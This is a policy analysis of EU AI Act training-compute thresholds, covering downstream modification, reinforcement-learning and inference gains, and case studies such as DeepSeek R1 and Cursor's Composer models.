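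It is also hard to tell which releases a summary covers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Dublin research group AIAL, found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. AIAL accepts that OpenAI would not need a second summary if Luna were Sol's base, unless the two differed significantly. Even that exception is doubtful, because the Commission's guidelines consider significant change only when a different firm does the further training. Google covers a whole model family in one document, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries for models in the same family. The Commission could clear up much of this by requiring companies to state which pretraining run each release came from.

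### Further training by another firm

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not specify who is responsible when one firm modifies another's model. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

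The Commission decides case by case whether a firm is a downstream modifier, and an important factor is who controls the weights. A customer that fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service may never hold the weights, so the fine-tuning could count as the developer's.

The limit is a fraction because the compute needed for a given modification grows with the size of the model. Training on a trillion extra tokens takes ten times as much compute if the model has ten times the parameters. A fixed limit would catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones. The Commission also argues that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how a modification above a third would change the risks. It cites no experiment for choosing a third over, say, a fifth, and it acknowledged in July 2025 that few modifications might currently be that large.

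A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the base model's compute uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the base poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. The lower figure can be much stricter than a third of the base's actual compute. For a base that took 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a third would be 2.0 × 10^24, which is sixty times the lower figure. A modifier should therefore ask for the base's compute in its contract, or estimate it from published parameter and token counts.

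An estimate near the limit needs care. If the compute figures for the base model and the modification can each be wrong by 30 percent, a modification that appears to use 18 percent of the base model's compute could use more than a third.

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and public summary cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it also needs an authorised representative in the Union. If the base model already poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties in full.

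That presumption applies only to modifiers that use more than a third of the base model's training compute. If a firm adds 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, its additional compute exceeds the systemic-risk threshold but is only 24 percent of the base model's. Under the indicative test, the firm therefore takes on none of a provider's duties.

### One base and two modifications

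Suppose a developer has pretrained a model with 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. The limit for further training by another firm is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

| | Modification of 1 × 10^24 | Modification of 4.2 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the base's compute | 17 percent | 70 percent |
| Combined total | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |
| If the original developer does it | Same model; the developer updates its documents and keeps monitoring | Same model; the developer notifies and takes on the systemic-risk duties |
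| If another firm does it | The firm does not become a provider | The firm becomes a provider, documents its changes, notifies and takes on the systemic-risk duties |

In both cases, if another firm does the further training, the original developer still owes the ordinary duties for its own 6.0 × 10^24 FLOP model.

The firm that adds 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP contributes less than half the threshold itself, but it has to notify because the base model's compute counts toward its model's total.

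For slightly larger bases, the two tests leave a gap. With a base of 9 × 10^24 and a modification of 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, but the modification is only 22 percent of the base. The modifier is not a provider under the indicative test, and the original developer did not do the training that crossed the threshold. This can happen with any base between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The Commission could still hold the modifier responsible by arguing that a third is only an indicator and that the model's systemic risk has changed significantly, but it would be better to say so in advance.

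With RL, the result can depend on whether the compute used to generate attempts counts. Suppose the firm in the example used 3.2 × 10^24 of its 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP to generate attempts and only about 10^24 to train on the best of them. If only parameter updates count, as they do for models without systemic risk, the firm may have used about 17 percent of the base model's compute and would not be a provider. The cumulative count, which includes generation, is 70 percent. A firm whose combined total might exceed 10^25 FLOP needs the cumulative figure anyway and should use it for both tests.

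### Cursor's training on Kimi K2.5

Cursor's Composer models show how far a modifier's training compute can now exceed a third of the original model's. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a data mix that was mostly code. It then used RL on realistic programming tasks, generating several attempts at each problem and updating all the model's parameters based on the quality of the solutions.

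Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor would then have used three times as much compute as Moonshot, or nine times the one-third limit. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports the quarter as a share of pretraining alone, which would make Cursor's total contribution larger. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85 percent, which is nearly six times the base model's compute and 17 times the limit. These are the company's own figures, but they would have to be far off for either model to fall within the limit.

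It is harder to say whether the Composer models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog, reports that Moonshot trained the earlier Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, with 32 billion active parameters. That implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and K2.5 presumably took at least as much. Given Cursor's shares, the totals would be at least 1.2 × 10^25 for Composer 2 and 2 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5. Composer 2 is close enough to the threshold that its status could depend on whether Cursor's figures include the compute used to generate attempts in RL.

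Cursor would probably have a weak argument that Composer is too narrow to be a general-purpose model. Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialised for software engineering, but the Commission counts code as text, and Composer can also search the web, answer questions and write plans.

If Cursor is a provider, its public summary only has to cover the training it added. Moonshot's summary should cover the rest, but the only summary AIAL could find from a Chinese provider was MiniMax's. Readers would then learn about Cursor's data but nothing about Moonshot's base model.

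It is also unclear whether Composer 2.5 is a new model or a later stage of Composer 2. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, which Moonshot, not Cursor, did for these models. The question may not come up for Cursor's next model, which Cursor is training from scratch with SpaceXAI.

Regulators also need to know that a model is a modification, and a modifier can leave its base model undisclosed more easily than it can hide a large pretraining run. eWeek reports that Cursor did not mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2 and confirmed the connection only after users found references to it. Moonshot then said Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 as part of an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces.

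### Judging by behaviour instead

The amount of compute used to modify a model does not measure how much the model changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose measuring the change itself in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*. They wrote as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, and the Commission has not adopted their method.

The experts prefer to test the original and modified models and estimate each one's level in four broad cognitive domains. An evaluator then adds up the sizes of the differences, whether gains or losses, to get the distance between the models. If the original's levels were 3, 3, 3 and 3 and the modified model's were 4, 3, 3 and 5, the distance would be 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. A distance above a chosen limit would suggest a new model. The experts prefer a sum to the largest single difference because successive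 changes in the same direction add up, so an evaluator can track a series of small updates.

Another option is to compare answers question by question, since two models can get the same score while answering different questions correctly. The experts suggest a measure called CAPA, calculated as (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. If expected agreement is 0.6 and observed agreement is 0.8, CAPA is 0.5. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with complete confidence, including the same mistakes.

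The experts favour the broad profile because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform. But the profile can miss a model that has improved at only a few tasks, some of which may be dangerous. Composer is an awkward case for the same reason, since it is clearly a new model by compute, but its profile might show little change outside the abilities that programming requires.

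Pacchiardi and colleagues also think it should not matter who modified the model. A reasoning model made by the original developer could therefore count as new if its behaviour had changed enough, which the lifecycle rule does not allow. Their approach suits a period when much of the progress comes from further training of old base models, but it would leave developers less certain of their duties. Developers can estimate compute before training, but they can measure a change in behaviour only afterwards.

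The experts regard the limit for either measure as a policy choice and do not set one. Question-by-question results depend heavily on which benchmarks an evaluator picks, and the experts concede that either kind of testing may be moderately burdensome. Compute could serve as a less burdensome proxy only if experiments show that it predicts behavioural change. But some methods achieve more per unit of compute than others, and quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision, can change its behaviour with no further training.

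They propose testing such proxies one method at a time, by applying different amounts of a modification to several models and measuring how far each profile moves. They would set a limit only if the relationship is strong. As a worked example, they quantise three small, older models. The same experiment for large-scale RL would be far more expensive, but developers already have some of the data. Cursor tested Composer 2 repeatedly during RL and saw its scores rise throughout the run. If companies gave the Commission similar results across a wide range of tasks, along with the compute used at each stage, it could check whether a third is close to the right limit.

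## Testing the compute measure against post-training and reinforcement learning gains

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with similar amounts of compute have similar abilities. To test this, an evaluator can compare the scores of two models with roughly the same total training compute on the same benchmarks. If one scores far higher, the difference comes from something the total doesn't measure.

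The two models being compared should be about the same age, because training methods improve every year. Ideally one is a further-trained version of the other, so that only the post-training differs. Even then, part of a reasoning model's gain comes from writing longer answers, which uses inference compute rather than training compute.

An evaluator can also reverse the test by comparing the total training compute of two equally capable models. This is more useful to a regulator because it shows how far below a compute threshold a model can be and still match one above it.

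### GPT-4o and o1

In 2025 Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, the o1 reasoning model at its highest effort setting. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77 percent. On the hardest tier of the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50 percent and o1-high scored 95 percent. Epoch thinks the reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of the compute OpenAI had spent pretraining GPT-4o, which would make o1's total training compute less than 10 percent higher than GPT-4o's.

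Epoch adds that GPT-4o would hardly have improved if OpenAI had spent the same compute on more pretraining. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, this is inferred from scaling laws and hasn't been tested by experiment. The inference is safe, though, because on the logarithmic scale those laws use, 10 percent more compute is only about one twenty-fourth of a tenfold increase.

The weak point of this comparison is its pairing of o1 with GPT-4o. Epoch acknowledges that o1 may not have started from GPT-4o and that its figure for o1's compute is a guess. If OpenAI built o1 on a larger unreleased model, the comparison shows much less.

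### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its models to make the starting point clear. It released the open-weight model V3 in December 2024, then applied RL to the V3 base model to produce R1-Zero. R1-Zero was an intermediate step towards R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025. At the start of RL, the model solved 10 percent of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students. After 8,000 training steps, it solved 71 percent.

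The 10 percent score is for a raw base model, which few people would use without further training. The released version of V3, which had ordinary post-training, scored 39 percent on the same competition. The finished R1 scored 80 percent, so a doubling is a fairer measure of the gain than a sevenfold increase.

The gain was also uneven. In DeepSeek's own tests, scores rose from 36 percent for V3 to 66 percent for R1 on a set of coding problems, and from 59 to 72 percent on GPQA Diamond. They rose only from 42 to 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified, which uses bugs from real software projects, and DeepSeek attributed this smaller gain to a shortage of suitable RL data. Scores on short factual questions rose from 25 to 30 percent, and R1 was slightly worse than V3 at following instructions.

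Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* puts the RL compute at about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For RL, the estimate assumes 8,000 steps, 1,024 questions per step, 64 attempts at each question and 4,000 tokens per attempt. At 8 operations per parameter for each token, which allows for the extra compute V3's attention mechanism needs, this gives about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek had not disclosed the numbers of questions and attempts, so Epoch took them from an earlier DeepSeek project and called them its biggest source of uncertainty.

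Epoch's estimate of the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning (RL) was too high. DeepSeek later disclosed the training time, which *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports as 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75 percent of pretraining. At the peak chip speed Epoch assumed, that provides at most 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than Epoch's estimate. If the chips ran at 23 percent of peak speed, as Epoch calculated for V3's pretraining, the RL took about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

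R1-Zero's RL may have taken far less compute. When DeepSeek trained a smaller model in the same way, it used 512 attempts per step, whereas Epoch had assumed about 65,000 for R1-Zero. If R1-Zero also used 512, its RL would have taken only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and the chips would have been idle nearly all the time. That seems extreme, but chips do sit idle during RL while slow attempts finish. Chip hours are therefore a poor substitute in RL for the operation count that the law uses.

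According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek put the whole cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, about 5 percent of the roughly $6 million spent on the base model. This corrected share makes R1 harder for compute thresholds to handle than it first appeared, because DeepSeek doubled the model's AIME score with an addition smaller than the 30 percent error the European Commission allows in a compute estimate.

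### What happens as RL grows

RL took little compute in these cases because developers had barely used it before. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates how much more RL compute a developer needs for each further gain. His main evidence is two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which plot the model's AIME score against RL compute and against the compute it used to answer. A roughly hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, a developer would need 10,000 times more RL compute to go from 20 to 80 percent.

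A later OpenAI chart fits the pattern. Across o1 and its successor o3, the AIME score rose from 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew about 10,000-fold, a gain of about 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute.

The extra RL needed to gain those 15 points raises a model's total training compute by a larger factor when the developer already does more RL relative to pretraining. If RL compute is a fraction r of pretraining compute, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by (1 + 10r)/(1 + r).

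| RL compute as a share of pretraining, before the increase | Total compute after ten times as much RL |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.09 times the earlier total |
| 10 percent | 1.8 times |
| 100 percent | 5.5 times |

A developer in the first row gains its 15 points with almost no change in total training compute. In the last row, a developer that starts at 2 × 10^24 FLOP ends at 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The compute measure therefore works worst when a training method is new and developers still use little compute on it, and it improves as they use more.

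xAI seems to have reached the last row with Grok 4. Ord puts the model's post-training at around 10^26 FLOP and sees little improvement for it, while half of Epoch's estimate for the whole model would be about 2.5 × 10^26. On either figure, xAI spent at least ten times the entire EU threshold on RL alone. Ord attributes this to the inefficiency of RL, though one disappointing model can't show whether the fault lay in RL generally or in xAI's methods.

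One reason to expect RL to be inefficient is that a model may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether the final answer was right, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction for every token it predicts. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that the sparser feedback cuts the information a model can learn from each hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

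Ord also makes what he calls an educated guess about how RL compares with pretraining. Earlier research suggests that a developer would need about 1,000 times more compute for answering to match the improvement from one early GPT generation to the next. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as answering does for the same improvement, so it would take about a million times more RL compute. Developers have already increased RL compute by about that much while at most doubling their total compute, but they could not afford to do it again.

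Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis of its original charts, and Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. Better methods can also steepen the curve. Khatri and colleagues' improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a widely used older one, although they tested it at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. Epoch thinks OpenAI had little reason to make its early RL efficient when it cost so little.

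If Ord is right, further RL gains will require compute that shows up in the total measured against a threshold. But developers will keep finding gains that the total doesn't reflect if RL methods keep improving as fast as Epoch suspects.

### Controlled experiments

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours training models on maths problems to find out how scores grow with RL compute. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

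gain so far = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the model's score before RL, A is the ceiling that its score approaches, and C is the compute used. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 1, the model has made half its gain at C_mid, three quarters at three times C_mid and nine tenths at nine times C_mid, after which more compute adds very little.

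The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the model's scores up to 100,000 hours. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one case, they raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 just by using more precise numbers in the model's final layer. A regulator could not have told the two runs apart from their FLOP totals alone.

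Larger models had higher ceilings, which suggests that pretraining still matters. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined this with chess, where it was feasible to vary both pretraining and post-training. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and used RL on puzzles with known solutions. A model's loss after pretraining predicted its score after a given amount of RL, and models with longer pretraining also improved faster during RL. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text.

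The researchers then asked how best to divide a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. With a small budget, the best results came from using nearly all of it for pretraining, but the best share for RL grew with the budget. For a 20-million-parameter model, it rose from 5 to 32 percent. This supports counting both stages together. Two models with the same total compute can still differ a lot if one developer divides it badly, but developers that divide it well should get similar results.

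The main chess experiments used tiny models and at most 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP of pretraining compute, about 150,000 times less than the EU threshold. Khatri and colleagues' longest run used about as many chip-hours as R1-Zero, on newer chips. No published experiment of this kind comes near the scale of Grok 4.

It is also unclear whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it better at using those it already has. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used RL to train two open models, of 12 and 14 billion parameters, on maths problems. They measured how often each model solved a problem in one attempt and at least once in 1,024 attempts. The most common result, especially in maths, was that RL raised the one-attempt success rate and lowered the 1,024-attempt rate. On those tests, the base model could solve more of the problems than the RL-trained model, but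 a user would have to try hundreds of times and recognise a correct answer.

One exception was a planning puzzle that the larger model almost never solved, where RL raised its success rate from 4 to 10 percent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent over 1,024 attempts. Shen and colleagues likewise found that, on hard chess puzzles, RL led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before. RL can therefore enable a model to do something it practically could not do before, and the amount of compute is a poor predictor of when this will happen.

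The compute measure also does not indicate which abilities will change. After training on the same maths problems, Cheng and colleagues' two models often moved in opposite directions on tasks outside maths. The larger model's whole RL run took at most about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, calculated from the number of attempts and their maximum length. That amount is small enough to be lost in rounding any total near a legal threshold.

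### Open-weight models and the thresholds

Developers of open-weight models often publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can calculate the models' pretraining compute. The table applies the short formula from the Commission's guidelines to models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. It also includes two closed models, Cursor's Composer 2.5 and Grok 4, for comparison. The total for R1 includes reinforcement learning, but the Kimi K2 figure covers only pretraining.

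| Model | Weights | Basis of the estimate | FLOP | 10^25 | 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Open | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | V3 plus about 5 percent | 3.5 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | At least as much as K2 | At least 3 × 10^24 | Probably below | Below |
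| Composer 2.5 | Closed | K2.5's compute is 15 percent of the total | At least 2 × 10^25 | Above | Probably below |
| Grok 4 | Closed | Epoch AI's estimate | 5 × 10^26 | Above | Above |

The open models are well below the EU threshold of 10^25. With 37 billion active parameters, DeepSeek would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach it in pretraining, three times what it used. To reach California's threshold of 10^26, it would have needed 450 trillion, close to Epoch's estimate for all the unique text on the indexed web. A developer that keeps the number of active parameters this low could hardly reach California's threshold through pretraining alone.

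R1 was nevertheless about as capable as the best closed model available when DeepSeek released it. DeepSeek published results for both R1 and o1 on 11 benchmarks, and o1 was ahead on six. Epoch suspects that o1 was slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish results from tests they do well on. On ChatbotArena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers, R1 tied for first place with o1 and one of Google's Gemini models in late January 2025, after the site adjusted for writing style. Ord puts the pretraining compute behind o3 at about 10^25 FLOP. If o1 used a similar amount, R1 roughly matched o1 with about a third of the pretraining compute.

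RL does not explain all of this. V3 also outperformed Meta's Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, while using about half as much compute, and Epoch attributes most of that efficiency gain to better model design. Before any large-scale RL, V3 was ahead of GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond and at fixing real software faults. The benefit of greater compute is clearer in factual knowledge, where R1 answered 30 percent of short questions correctly and o1 answered 47 percent.

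The developers just below a threshold also have the strongest reasons to get more out of each operation, because they have less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in a year as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A trend fitted to the largest American developers will therefore tend to underestimate the capabilities of the models that a threshold exempts.

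Composer 2.5 is different because its further training used enough compute to take it above the EU threshold. Cursor's figures imply that it used about 1.9 times as much compute on further training for this version as for Composer 2 to get the 11-point rise on its own benchmark. The tests are different and Cursor's methods will have changed between the two versions, so this rise is not comparable with o1's gains. But by 2026 at least one company was using enough compute to get post-training gains that the increase was visible in the compute total.

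### Compute outside the count

Distillation, synthetic data and reward models can all improve a model without adding much to its own training compute. With distillation, most of the compute usually goes into training the parent model, and the EU count leaves that compute out. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an early example. This small language model kept 97 percent of its parent's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters, and training it took 3 percent of the compute used to train the parent.

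DeepSeek used a related method on six smaller open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. It trained them, without any RL, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by one of its own RL-trained models. Training even the largest took less than 10^22 FLOP. The examples totaled only about 4 billion tokens, so generating them would have taken only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP even if DeepSeek had discarded nine attempts for every one it kept. A rule that counts all the compute used to generate synthetic data would therefore still leave out the training of the model that wrote the examples, which gave them nearly all their value.

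Generating synthetic data can also account for a large share of a model's total compute. Epoch estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model, and calls this a fairly extreme case. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote much of that data. Developers now also use models to filter data, and Moonshot used them to create practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. It isn't obvious which of these uses a rule about synthetic data covers.

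Reward models matter most where an automatic check can't grade the answer. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off between a simple right-or-wrong check, which takes little compute but gives the model little to learn from, and a trained reward model, which can score each step of the reasoning but takes more compute to run. A developer may also generate millions of answers to train the reward model. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their reward models and a "universal verifier" for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The EU count excludes the compute used to train such models.

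The compute measure also leaves out research on methods, which is a large omission. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what companies including MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) spent on compute with the cost of training the models they later released. Most of the money went on other work. Excluding this work is reasonable because a company's experiments may benefit many models, and there is no fair way to divide the compute among them.

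### Hooker's criticism and the case for a filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the general case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that compute is a poor measure of risk because the relationship between them is uncertain and changes quickly, and that lawmakers who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She wrote before OpenAI announced o1, and reasoning models have since provided much better evidence for her argument than she had.

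Her criticism also applies to the link between benchmark scores and danger. A model that becomes much better at maths competitions is not necessarily more dangerous, and one that gains a single harmful skill may score almost the same on general tests. Cheng and colleagues found that similar training can improve one model's performance on a task and worsen another's, which suggests that compute is an even worse guide to particular skills than to overall ability.

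Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only has to find the models worth examining. In their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. They advise against using compute to track fixed levels of capability over time, but would use it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think every other measure available before release is worse. Epoch and its Google DeepMind co-authors make a similar case and expect the most capable models to keep coming from the developers that spend the most on compute. They also warn that compute could become a poor guide even for this purpose if it accounts for a shrinking share of what makes models capable.

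Grok 4 crosses every threshold without being clearly better than its rivals, but when a compute filter catches a model like this, the only harm is some unnecessary testing. R1 is a more serious problem for the argument for using compute as a filter. In January 2025 it was clearly among the 10 to 20 most advanced models in the world, yet its training compute was just over a third of the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so R1's benchmark results made it at least a strong candidate for the class the threshold is meant to identify.

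Defenders of the compute measure can still argue that this was temporary. Larger developers soon applied similar methods to larger base models, and if RL comes to need more compute, as Ord expects, it will be harder to match the leaders with a third of their compute. The filter would then identify the leading models again. It would still miss models that reach last year's frontier with less compute, which matters a great deal if last year's models could already help someone cause serious harm.

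The Commission can find out how often this happens more easily than outsiders can. It can compare the compute totals that providers above 10^25 FLOP report with the results of their evaluations. But the models that the threshold misses are all below it, where providers do not notify the Commission, so it would also have to ask those providers for their compute totals and test their models.

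## Allowing for compute spent when a model runs

A model below a compute threshold can become more capable after training ends, because its users can spend more computation on each task. The EU's cumulative count can include inference that developers run during training to produce RL attempts or synthetic data. Inference at deployment doesn't change the model's weights, and no legal count includes it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes the EU threshold, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary approach as not addressing inference, but for the EU this is accurate only for inference at deployment.

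DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used inference both in training and at deployment. In training, it played 29 million games against itself, running its neural network thousands of times to search ahead. DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search favoured, then repeated this with the improved network. According to Ord, the finished program had a rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, while the best human players are in the low 3,000s. The weights were the same in both cases, so the whole difference came from inference at deployment.

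Ord thinks a similar loop might work for language models. A developer would let a model reason at length, train a new version to give equally good answers directly, and repeat. As of October 2025, he had not seen any laboratory succeed at this. Ord believes a company could keep the improved models to itself without oversight until it put one on the EU market. Ansari, however, cites legal research finding that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions.

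### How extra inference improves results

The simplest way to spend more compute when a model runs is to have it reason for longer. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which helps it break a problem into parts and correct its mistakes.

A model can also attempt the same problem many times, and a program or person then picks the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99 percent chance in 500. Real gains are usually smaller because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The program or person also has to recognise the correct attempt, so repeated sampling works best in fields such as programming, where automatic tests can check each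 result.

Search combines these methods by having the model produce several partial solutions and using a scoring process to decide which to develop further. An agent is a model that works through a task with tools such as a web browser or a command line. A single task can take hundreds of calls to the model, each based on the results of earlier actions.

Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, explain why developers were slow to adopt these methods for language models. Earlier models produced too many weak answers for extra attempts to be worthwhile, and companies preferred the largely one-time cost of training to a cost that recurs with every use.

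### The exchange rate with training compute

Ord reports that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, but the gains often level off after inference has increased by a few orders of magnitude. His figures come from *Trading off compute in training and inference*. In that paper, published more than a year before OpenAI announced o1, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied five techniques and found that the amount of training compute that inference can replace depends on the task. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP.

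| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training compute it replaces | Training compute a 10^24 model could match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks, if they need no special facts or narrow skills | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times | 10^25 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times | 10^26 |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^27 to 10^28 |

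Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest compute savings only in programming and formal mathematical proofs. Combining techniques usually yields less than the sum of their separate gains because they often work in similar ways. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes the trade-off as limited to a range that is often a few orders of magnitude.

Developers can also spend more compute on training to save compute when the model runs. A company with many users has reason to train a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected that the widely sold version of a model would use little inference compute, while the company's own staff or a few customers could use more and get much better performance. A regulator that tests only the widely sold version may underestimate what the model can do.

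### Ord's example of a 10^24 model

In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like a model trained with 10^27. Ord's earlier essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives a rule of thumb for such cases:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 10,000 times more inference is an increase of four orders of magnitude. The calculation is then 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, which corresponds to about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Across the exchange rate's range of weights, from 0.5 to 1, the model matches between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. Ord's 10^27 is well within that range.

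The plateau makes more difference. With a weight of 0.7, if the gains stop once inference has grown a hundredfold, the model matches one trained with only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, however much more inference its user runs. If they stop at a thousandfold, it matches one trained with about 1.3 × 10^26. Reaching 10^27 is therefore realistic only for tasks whose answers are easy to check. But the model needs only about 27 times as much inference to match one at the EU threshold, and about 720 times as much to match one at California's. The example is extreme, but a much milder version is enough to cause problems for a training threshold.

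Ord cites a chart from ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, as evidence that models can use so much inference. In the chart, performance keeps rising from o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model, to o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute. The chart compares different models, so it does not show that any single model improves over the whole range.

Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested Ord's example against public benchmark results in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. He wrote it on a fellowship at MIRI, a research institute that has proposed an international agreement built on compute thresholds. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, models in one band of training compute needed 111,300 tokens, while models with about a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla reports a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of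 25, but the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14. Both factors are within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of 10 to 100. If the rate stayed constant, 10,000 times more inference would replace about 700 times more training compute at a factor of 25 and about 2,800 times more at a factor of 14. The exchange rate alone therefore does not rule out Ord's 10^27.

Ruiloba Portilla's stronger objection is that scores levelled off with more tokens in every half-year of releases he examined. But each point on his curves averages the ten best runs at a given token count, so different models make up different parts of a curve, and it may level off where no single model does. He also left out repeated sampling, which worked over the widest range of compute in the 2023 study. On most of his benchmarks, scores peaked at higher token counts over time.

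He also compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one used nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every token budget. It gained about five times as much as the smaller one from each additional token on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on an agent benchmark. A regulator would find it hard to set one legal exchange rate between training compute and compute spent at run time that was fair to both models.

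### Measurements from 2026

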